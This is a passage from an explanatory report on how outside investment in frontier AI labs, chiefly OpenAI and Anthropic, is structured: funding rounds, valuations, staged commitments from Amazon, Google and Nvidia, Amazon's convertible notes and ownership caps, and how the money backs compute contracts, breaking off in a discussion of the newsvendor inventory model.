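# How large outside investments in frontier AI labs affect competition between developers and investors' influence over them

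## Who funds frontier AI labs, and how much they have put in

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two frontier labs that depend most on outside investors. OpenAI's largest funding round, in March 2026, was nominally $122 billion. In one week of November 2026, Anthropic sold almost $118 billion of new stock. Many of the biggest investors also sell the labs chips and cloud computing, and some build rival models. Their investments therefore affect how the labs compete and may also give investors some say over what the labs do.

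### Why a lab needs money so early

Frontier labs need chips, data centres and power to train models and run them for customers, and they have to order this compute well before they know what their next models will earn. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites two press reports on OpenAI's finances. The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments. The Financial Times reported that its net revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the end of September, up 77% from a year earlier. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. OpenAI doesn't have to pay it all at once, and its revenue is growing fast, but someone has to cover the gap in the meantime.

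In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells stock to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of that document, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Mowshowitz also found that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

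Oreskovic also gives a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, which is mostly an accounting loss on Anthropic's convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares on terms fixed in advance. When the shares become more valuable, so does the debt, and the accounts show the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic needs outside money far more for the compute it has promised to buy over the coming years than for anything it has spent so far.

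### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. The pre-money valuation excludes the new cash and the post-money valuation includes it, so the new investors' stake is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation.

Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors therefore valued the company at $900 billion before the new money, and their $65 billion bought about 6.7% of it. If they had still valued Anthropic at $380 billion, as they did in February, the same investment would have bought 14.6%. Labs care so much about valuation because a high one lets them raise large sums while giving up little of the company.

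The reported amount raised can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, but that $35 billion of this was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the $122 billion round comes to at most $87 billion.

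Pledged money is also easy to count twice. Quartz (2026) noted that $15 billion of the $65 billion Series H was money that hyperscalers (the operators of the largest cloud data centres) had committed earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon, so adding the earlier pledges to the round counts that $15 billion twice. Google's purchase of Anthropic stock in November raises the same problem. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the purchase brought Anthropic about $10 billion in cash and cut the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Because the purchase fulfilled part of an earlier commitment, Google's total commitment did not grow by the full $10 billion.

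### Who the investors are

A financial investor wants a return on its shares and has no other large interest in the lab. KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of Anthropic's backers, includes many such investors: venture capital firms such as Spark Capital, Lightspeed and Sequoia, the fund manager Fidelity, and GIC, a sovereign wealth fund that invests Singapore's state money. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were reportedly to lead OpenAI's latest round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Coatue also helped lead two of Anthropic's rounds, so even a purely financial investor can back competing labs.

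A strategic investor is also the lab's supplier, distributor, customer or competitor. According to KSL, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing and AI chips. Google also owns Google DeepMind, whose models compete with Claude.

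Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, about two thirds. In Anthropic's Series H, hyperscalers accounted for $15 billion of the $65 billion, and financial investors led the round. Anthropic is more tied to its suppliers than this comparison suggests, because they invested early, when shares were cheap. The amount an investor has put in is therefore a poor guide to how much of the lab it owns. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, that Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the November listing and Google 13.4%. Amazon's convertible notes, with $6.2 billion of principal, give it a claim on 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Nvidia paid $10 billion in November for 120 million shares, at $83 each.

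Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division don't hold funding rounds. Their parent companies earn large profits from advertising on search and social media, and management can decide how much of that to spend on models without agreeing on a share price with outside investors first.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, falls between the two groups. It started out selling its own shares to outside investors. In February 2026 it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion, up from $800 billion for SpaceX the year before. So xAI now has a parent with another business to draw on. But that parent raises outside money too: it went public in June 2026 and, by Oreskovic's figures, took in $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

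### The main rounds

| Date | Lab and round | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Undisclosed | Microsoft | OpenAI's announcement |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | About $10 billion | About $29 billion | Microsoft | Press reports |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | OpenAI's announcement; press reports for the lead |
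| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | OpenAI's announcement; press reports for the lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion, $35 billion of it conditional | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Bloomberg Law |
| November 2026, still open | OpenAI | About $11 billion of $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | UAE investors and Coatue, reportedly | Deutscher; Dina |
| 2021 | Anthropic, Series A | $124 million | Undisclosed | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | KSL |
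| May 2023 | Anthropic, Series C | $450 million | Undisclosed | Spark Capital | KSL |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | KSL |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | KSL |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | KSL |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion, $15 billion of it pledged earlier | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Anthropic; Quartz |
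| November 2026 | Anthropic, stock market listing | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale | $1.03 to $1.51 trillion, depending on the share count | Public investors; seven suppliers in the private sale | Anthropic's announcements; Cape Fear Advisors |

Anthropic raised less than $1 billion in its Series B in 2022, and again in its Series D around the turn of 2024. Amazon and Google also invested in the company through convertible notes, separately from its lettered funding rounds.

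The steepest climb is Anthropic's. Its valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, and with Series H it passed OpenAI's.

Total funding is harder to establish than the size of a single round. OpenAI's main rounds since 2019 add up to about $190 billion, including the $35 billion that depends on Amazon's conditions. For Anthropic, adding Mowshowitz's figure of $141 billion to the roughly $117 billion that Zinner reports the company expected to keep from its November share sales gives about $258 billion. If these figures are right, Anthropic has received considerably more outside cash than OpenAI, though OpenAI started years earlier.

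### OpenAI's latest round

According to a Financial Times account relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in September 2026 and wanted investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more. By 25 October, the valuation on offer had fallen to $1.25 trillion, and Dina's sources were calling the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. Six days later, the fundraising target was down to about $20 billion, after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

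Deutscher, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more to follow. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then said publicly that the round was still open and that its valuation was almost one and a half times March's (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*, 2026). Her remark is consistent with the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in the press, which is 1.47 times March's $852 billion.

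Whether the round has grown since then is unclear, and probably it hasn't by much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a social media post of 12 November that credited CNBC with a figure of $15 billion. But on 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, still put the money secured at about $11 billion, and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The Financial Times account is later and has better sourcing, so $11 billion is the safer number. (The $15 billion might include commitments that investors had not yet paid. That's a guess.)

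The same account describes weak demand. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), which also relays the story, adds that the biggest concern is OpenAI's valuation, followed by its ability to raise cash. Faisal reports that the company has moved its own listing to the first half of 2027.

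Still, the price is 47% above March's. OpenAI has had trouble selling as many shares as it wanted at that price, which is a milder problem than having to sell below the last round's price.

### What Anthropic's listing raised, and what it made the company worth

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time and the shares begin trading on an exchange. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic set the price for its IPO at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first indicated (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the 980 million shares in the offering came to about $81 billion. Anthropic sold 956 million of them for about $79 billion, and existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds.

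The $81 billion total rose within two days because the underwriters, the banks that manage such a sale, used their full option to buy 147 million more shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the total as $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale alongside. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

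What the listing made Anthropic worth is less settled. News reports and analysts multiplied the same $83 by different numbers of shares, and Cape Fear Advisors traced each number to the final prospectus:

- **About $1.03 trillion** counts 12.37 billion shares, those outstanding under accounting rules.
- **About $1.10 trillion** counts 13.22 billion. It adds 847 million shares that Anthropic contributed to its Public Benefit Fund. These legally exist, but a wholly owned subsidiary holds them, so the accountants leave them out. With the underwriters' extra shares this figure becomes $1.11 trillion.
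- **About $1.51 trillion** counts 18.14 billion. It adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later: staff options and unvested stock, the shares that Amazon's remaining notes can turn into, shares that it owes for matching employees' donations, and some that it held back from acquisitions.

Each of these share counts is valid. The narrow counts cover the shares that exist now, and the wide count comes closer to the number that will eventually exist. Most headlines on pricing day, including Oreskovic's, used the wide count. A day later the stock closed at $97, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a value of $1.3 trillion, which is $97 times 13.37 billion shares. The wide count would have given about $1.76 trillion. Because the two headlines used different counts, a reader comparing them would think that Anthropic had lost $200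 billion on a day when its shares rose 17%.

Which lab looks more valuable also depends on the share count used. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth less than OpenAI's $1.25 trillion on either of the narrow counts, but $1.51 trillion on the wide one. Private funding rounds conventionally use a wide count that includes options, so $1.51 trillion is probably the fairer figure to compare with OpenAI's valuation or with Anthropic's own $965 billion from May. An exact comparison would require the share counts behind those two private valuations.

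## How the investment commitments are structured

Strategic investors seldom pay an announced sum all at once. In April 2026 Amazon offered Anthropic $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites a CNBC report. That month Google also offered $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. The investor pays the later money in separate parts, called tranches, each due when a milestone is met, such as a revenue level or an amount of computing capacity. The announcements mostly left out the terms that determine how much the lab finally receives and how many shares it gives up in return. Anthropic published many of these terms in October, because a company that files for a US listing has to attach its important contracts.

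### From signature to shares

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reviews the financing terms in Anthropic's filing, which are similar for Google and Amazon. Each investor bought non-voting preferred shares, whose holders are normally paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up. Google paid about $10.0 billion under an agreement made in March 2026, and Amazon paid about $5.0 billion under one made in April. Each also promised a facility, a further pool of money that Anthropic can draw on later.

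Once Anthropic reaches a milestone, it still has to request the money, which it can do until December 2030 under the Google agreement. Part of an "up to" figure can therefore go unpaid either because the lab misses a milestone or because it prefers not to give up more of the company. Anthropic raised almost $118 billion from its November share sales, so it could well decide not to request some of the money.

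When Anthropic draws on Amazon's facility after the listing, Amazon receives shares up to an ownership cap, a contractual limit on an investor's stake in the lab. Amazon's cap is 12% and Google's is 14.99%, and each investor can waive its own. Zinner reports that any amount above the cap takes the form of an interest-free convertible note.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that in the published contracts, Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's money, the capacity units tied to Amazon's and several of the conversion prices. Securities rules permit this for information that a company treats as confidential and not material. Outsiders can see what sort of milestone applies but can't judge how hard it is to reach.

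### Why investors pay in stages

Economists worked out the reasons for staged investment by studying start-ups far smaller than these labs. The basic reason is that staging gives the investor the right to stop funding a project. Suppose a project costs $20 billion and is equally likely to be worth $30 billion or nothing (the numbers are invented). Its expected value is $15 billion, so an investor who pays everything at the start loses $5 billion on average. Now suppose the investor can pay $5 billion, find out whether the project works, and pay the other $15 billion only if it does. The expected cost falls to $5 billion + ½ × $15 billion = $12.5 billion, and the investor gains $2.5 billion on average.

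*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested this reasoning on 794 venture-backed companies. Investors provided money in shorter stages, and so checked on companies more often, in industries with few tangible assets, high research spending and market values far above book value. In those industries, investors can recover little by selling a failed company's assets, and founders can more easily keep spending on a project they privately know is going badly.

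*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models how a founder and an investor divide control of a company. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about other things, such as the company's mission or their own position. At some point they will disagree about a decision that no contract could have described in advance. If the founder always decides, the investor may expect too little back and refuse to invest, but if the investor always decides, the founder loses those other things even when the company is doing well. For some projects, the best contract ties control to a signal that both sides can verify, and the founder keeps control after good results but loses it to the investor after bad ones. Ordinary debt works like this, since a lender gains power over a company that defaults.

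Real venture capital contracts look a lot like the ones theory predicts. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies. The contracts often tied voting rights, board seats, shares of the proceeds and further financing to the company's performance. If a company did badly, the venture capitalists gained full control. If it did very well, they kept their financial claims but gave up most of their control.

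Frontier labs fit Gompers's profile because they spend heavily on research and most of their value lies in future growth. But their contracts are much less strict than the ones Kaplan and Strömberg studied. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google may defer a payment, which is a weaker right than withdrawing. Google and Amazon also hold non-voting shares, so a bad year would not give them control of Anthropic.

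Amazon's milestones depend on computing capacity under its own commercial agreements with Anthropic, so growth in Anthropic's business with Amazon releases more of the investment. The tranches therefore probably work as a sales incentive, which the theory leaves out, as well as a protection against failure.

### Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic

The announcement of this agreement mentioned up to $20 billion beyond the first payment, while the filing describes up to $15 billion, available in steps of $5 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G preferred stock and another $5 billion of Series H stock in the second quarter. Amazon's quarterly report stated that the Series H purchase left $15 billion available out of a $20 billion facility. The two figures differ because Amazon had already paid $5 billion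 of the $20 billion within weeks of signing, by joining Anthropic's May funding round.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, including the $8 billion it put into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the same total on 19 November in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, so Anthropic apparently drew nothing more from Amazon in between.

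Of the two $5 billion payments, one bought about 1.3% of Anthropic at February's valuation of $380 billion, roughly the price of the Series G stock, and the other bought about 0.5% at Series H's valuation of $965 billion.

Waiting was expensive for Amazon, although in the textbook case it protects the investor. Anthropic's share price rose so quickly that the increase outweighed the value of anything Amazon could have learned by holding back. Anthropic benefits from the delay because it gives up fewer shares the later it takes the money, as long as the price of each tranche follows the market. Several conversion prices are redacted, so it is hard to tell whether this applies to the remaining $15 billion.

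The capacity milestones raise a different problem because Amazon builds and runs the data centres. If the milestones count capacity that Amazon has delivered, a construction delay at Amazon would also postpone its payments to Anthropic. If they count capacity that Anthropic has ordered or used, Anthropic has more control over when they are met. Anthropic will probably take up a great deal of capacity either way, because it has separately promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

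### Google's conditional money: $20 billion or $30 billion?

Sources agree on Google's first payment to Anthropic but differ on how much more could follow. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, with another $30 billion to come if Anthropic hit performance targets. Rijo, who read the contracts attached to the filing, also puts the money that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. But the prospectus, as Zinner describes it, mentions only $20 billion of further financing, none of which Anthropic had drawn by 30 June. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, also found a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company" in the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

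Both numbers are probably right, for different dates. Lichtenberg puts Google's total investment before the listing at about $23 billion. Google had committed more than $3 billion before 2026, according to a TechCrunch report that Pixelmind AI reposted. That leaves about $20 billion for 2026, and the March purchase accounts for only half of it. The other $10 billion may have come in the May round, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had pledged earlier. Amazon supplied only $5 billion of that. If Google supplied the rest, its conditional commitment fell from $30 billion to $20 billion in May, just as Amazon's fell from $20 billion to $15 billion. This is an inference based on how closely the sums match.

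Any purchase under Google's option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing comes out of the $20 billion facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Adding the option to the facility therefore doesn't explain the $30 billion figure.

Google used the option in full in November. If the reconstruction is correct, over roughly eight months it has paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion it announced, and Anthropic can ask for $10 billion more.

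That last $10 billion depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, which is probably true, given that its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier. If growth stalled, Anthropic might miss the targets. Google could then withhold money when Anthropic most needed it, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for compute it had ordered when growth was stronger.

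### The conditions on OpenAI's money

Amazon set OpenAI a very different kind of milestone. It promised $50 billion and was to pay $15 billion of that first. The companies didn't name the conditions for the other $35 billion when OpenAI announced the round in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. During the negotiations, The Information had reported, citing three people involved, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which generally means AI on a par with human abilities. The final deal evidently kept this structure, but Bloomberg Law later mentioned only a technological milestone, so it is uncertain whether the contract uses the term AGI and, if so, how it defines it.

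A listing is an ideal milestone by Aghion and Bolton's standard, because nobody can dispute whether it has happened. AGI is a poor one, because The Information describes it as loosely defined and Amazon and OpenAI would both have billions of dollars at stake in the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft addressed this problem in their October 2025 agreement, which also attached consequences to AGI, by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Amazon and OpenAI may never need to settle whether AGI has been reached, since OpenAI can also earn the money by listing.

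OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so the $35 billion is still outstanding unless the two companies have agreed that OpenAI has passed the technological milestone. That sum is more than three times the roughly $11 billion OpenAI had secured in its latest round by the start of December. OpenAI therefore has a large financial reason to go public, on top of the money it would raise from public investors.

A similar condition applied earlier, when SoftBank led OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. The total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring its for-profit business by the end of that year. OpenAI finished in October. It had already announced the restructuring, so the condition can't have been the only reason for it, but the condition set a deadline and put up to $20 billion at stake.

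Nvidia's investment in OpenAI was much smaller than the figure first announced. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Letters of intent generally don't oblige either party to pay, and the companies never signed a contract for the full sum. Instead, Nvidia joined OpenAI's February 2026 funding round with $30 billion, and OpenAI committed to using 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the $100 billion investment probably wouldn't happen, because OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing.

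So $70 billion was dropped without anyone breaking a promise. Amazon's $35 billion is a firmer commitment because it is part of a completed funding round, and Anthropic's facilities are firmer still because the signed contracts are public.

### The suppliers' $26 billion

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's listing. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and the chipmaker AMD took $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron took $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC took $500 million. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), each company made its commitment separately and had to buy only if the public offering closed. The offering didn't depend on the suppliers' purchases.

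Anthropic saved the underwriters' fee of about 56 cents a share, or roughly $176 million on 313 million shares, by selling to the suppliers privately. The suppliers did not sign a lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after a listing, but securities law still restricts how they can resell shares from a private sale.

Nearly half of the money had been committed earlier. Google's $10 billion came from its existing facility. Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that AMD's $2.5 billion fulfilled part of a promise of up to $5.0 billion, which AMD had made in a hardware supply agreement in July.

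Nvidia's $10 billion purchase at the listing is harder to classify because it may fulfil an earlier promise. In November 2025, Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Cape Fear Advisors suggests, as its own inference, that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled that promise. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which draws on Anthropic's announcements, notes that the February funding round already included "a portion" of the Nvidia and Microsoft money. If Nvidia paid part of the promised $10 billion in February, its purchase at the listing must have included some new money. The same uncertainty applies to Microsoft's $1 billion.

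### What the labs have received

The table shows where the commitments stood at the end of November 2026. The Anthropic figures are fairly reliable because Anthropic and its largest investors publish accounts. OpenAI is still private, so the payments in its column are based on what the companies said they would do.

| Investor and lab | Promised | Paid | Still to come | Main condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
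| Amazon, Anthropic (April 2026) | Up to $25 billion | $10 billion | Up to $15 billion | Compute capacity | EconoTimes; Zinner |
| Google, Anthropic (March 2026) | Up to $40 billion | About $30 billion, $10 billion of it inferred | Up to $10 billion | Revenue; third-party compute agreements | Bloomberg; Zinner; Lichtenberg |
| Nvidia, Anthropic (November 2025) | Up to $10 billion | At least $10 billion in total, perhaps partly outside this promise | Unclear | Closing conditions | Rijo; Cape Fear Advisors |
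| Microsoft, Anthropic (November 2025) | Up to $5 billion | At least $1 billion in total | Unclear | Unclear | Rijo; Cape Fear Advisors |
| AMD, Anthropic (July 2026) | Up to $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | Terms of a hardware supply agreement | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Amazon, OpenAI (February 2026) | Up to $50 billion | $15 billion, if Amazon paid as planned | $35 billion | A listing or a technological milestone | Tom's Hardware; The Information |
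| Nvidia, OpenAI (February 2026) | $30 billion | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Tom's Hardware |

Amazon's earlier $8 billion for Anthropic and Google's earlier $3 billion or so come on top of these amounts.

### How Amazon's notes turn into shares

The oldest part of Amazon's investment is by far the most valuable. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes, of which $6.2 billion was still outstanding at the listing. The outstanding notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon pays an average of $3.37 per share ($6.2 billion ÷ 1.84 billion). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the price per share as about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year of the note.

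At the listing price of $83, those 1.84 billion shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the principal. The seven suppliers, by contrast, had promised a fixed amount of money. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that at $83 rather than $74, the middle of the range Anthropic first indicated, the suppliers' $26 billion bought 38 million fewer shares, while Amazon's claim was worth $16.6 billion more. An investor with a fixed number of shares gains from every rise in the price before conversion, and the existing shareholders give up correspondingly more.

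Amazon could not convert everything at once without waiving its 12% cap, and it chose not to waive it. At the listing, 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares converted. The other 1.55 billion, worth about $128 billion at $83, stayed behind in what the prospectus calls rollover notes. Together with its preferred stock, which also became common stock at the listing, Amazon then held 1.936 billion shares. Anthropic had 13.220 billion shares outstanding:

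1.936 ÷ 13.220 = 14.6%

This is above 12% because the cap uses a different denominator. *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, a Chinese-language report by 董 that draws on Yahoo Finance, describes the limit as 12% of Anthropic's "partially diluted" capital, which includes some shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If Amazon converted right up to the cap, the denominator is about 16.1 billion shares (1.936 billion ÷ 0.12), which is between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion in the widest count of Anthropic's shares. Exactly which unissued shares count towards the cap remains unclear.

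Full conversion would add the 1.548 billion shares in the rollover notes to Amazon's holding and also to the total:

(1.936 + 1.548) ÷ (13.220 + 1.548) = 3.484 ÷ 14.768 = 23.6%

Technopolis News gave slightly higher percentages, 14.7% and 23.8%, two days before trading began. Anthropic then enlarged the offering, which diluted every existing holder. The underwriters' extra shares have since reduced Amazon's holding to about 14.5%.

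The rollover notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the 12% cap. When Anthropic issues shares to others, every 100 new shares in the denominator make room for about 12 of Amazon's. For Amazon to hold all 3.48 billion shares within the cap, the denominator would have to reach 29 billion, 80% more than it seems to be now. Ordinary share issues are unlikely to raise it that far for many years.

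Amazon can convert its notes faster by waiving the cap or by selling some of its shares, since each share sold makes room for about one more to convert. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore convert its notes in stages, selling shares after each conversion to make room for the next.

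In the meantime, Amazon loses very little from the delay. The notes pay no interest, but their value rises and falls with that of the same fixed number of shares. They also protect Amazon in a collapse that shareholders would bear in full. The rollover notes convert at the lowest of the original price, the listing price and a ten-day average of the market price, so if Anthropic's stock fell below about $3.37, Amazon would receive more shares to compensate. If any notes haven't converted by maturity, Anthropic must repay the principal in cash or, if Amazon prefers, Amazon can deduct it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

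It is unclear why Amazon wants to keep a cap that it could waive. A smaller reported stake may attract less attention from competition authorities and simplify Amazon's accounts. The cap does little to limit Amazon's potential gain, since the notes give it an economic interest close to the full 23.6%.

It does affect what happens to new money. Amazon appears to be at its limit already. If Anthropic drew another $5 billion from the April facility, it would probably receive an interest-free loan that turns into shares at some later date, unless Amazon sold stock or waived the cap first. Google has more space. It held 13.4% of the outstanding shares after the listing, against a cap of 14.99%, and its last $10 billion would add less than one percentage point at the listing price. (Outsiders had badly misjudged that stake. In October 董 relayed a PitchBook analyst's estimate of about 5.6%.)

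Amazon and Anthropic, the two parties to the notes, disagree about their value. Amazon valued them at $97.9 billion at the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors found that at the end of September, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, because a company's valuation of its own debt reflects its credit risk and Amazon's estimate took expected share sales into account, but the size of the gap is unexplained. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on an exchange, both companies can use a daily market price.

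## How investment becomes computing power

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had nearly all the money it had raised when it filed for its listing. By then it had also arranged many gigawatts of compute, which it could do without spending that money because labs mostly rent their compute. Suppliers pay for the chips and buildings, partly because the lab has enough cash to cover the rent for a while even if its sales disappoint.

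### From an investor's dollar to a working chip

Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for new Anthropic shares. Anthropic receives the cash within days and puts most of it into short-term investments. It then signs a contract for several years of computing capacity. The supplier orders chips, builds or leases a data centre and arranges the electricity, using its own money or a loan. Anthropic generally starts paying once the supplier delivers working capacity, and by then most of the money comes from its customers. So the fund's $1 billion serves more to back Anthropic's commitment to the supplier than to pay for chips.

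Anthropic's May 2026 funding announcement lists up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google make its TPU AI chips. Anthropic couldn't have bought all this equipment outright. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At those prices, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 to $600 billion. Amazon's and Google's own chips are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, but the total would still be far more than Anthropic has raised.

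The supplier's work takes longest. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and buyers also have to reserve memory and packaging (the step that joins the chip to its memory) in advance. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre takes two to three years to become operational, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A site that needs new power lines may therefore have its building and chips ready years before it has enough electricity.

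Anthropic's contracts reflect these delays. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025, but its minimum payments only began a year later. It has also ordered TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. It also reports that Amazon had $165 billion of leases that hadn't started.

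A lab that needs computing power quickly can rent existing capacity, but at a higher price. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that short-term contracts cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes this capacity as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts and cites it as a main reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss.

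Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If it pays for some or all of the construction itself, that part of investors' money would go directly into buildings and equipment, and Anthropic would need more money at the start.

### Buying before demand is known

Long contracts are cheaper, but they make a wrong guess about demand more costly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this problem in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic buys too little computing power, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

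Taken literally, this would be extremely cautious. In a standard inventory model called the newsvendor problem, a buyer orders before demand is known. Let *u* be the profit lost on each missing unit and *o* the loss on each unneeded one. The buyer should keep ordering until the probability that demand falls below the order reaches

*u* ÷ (*u* + *o*)

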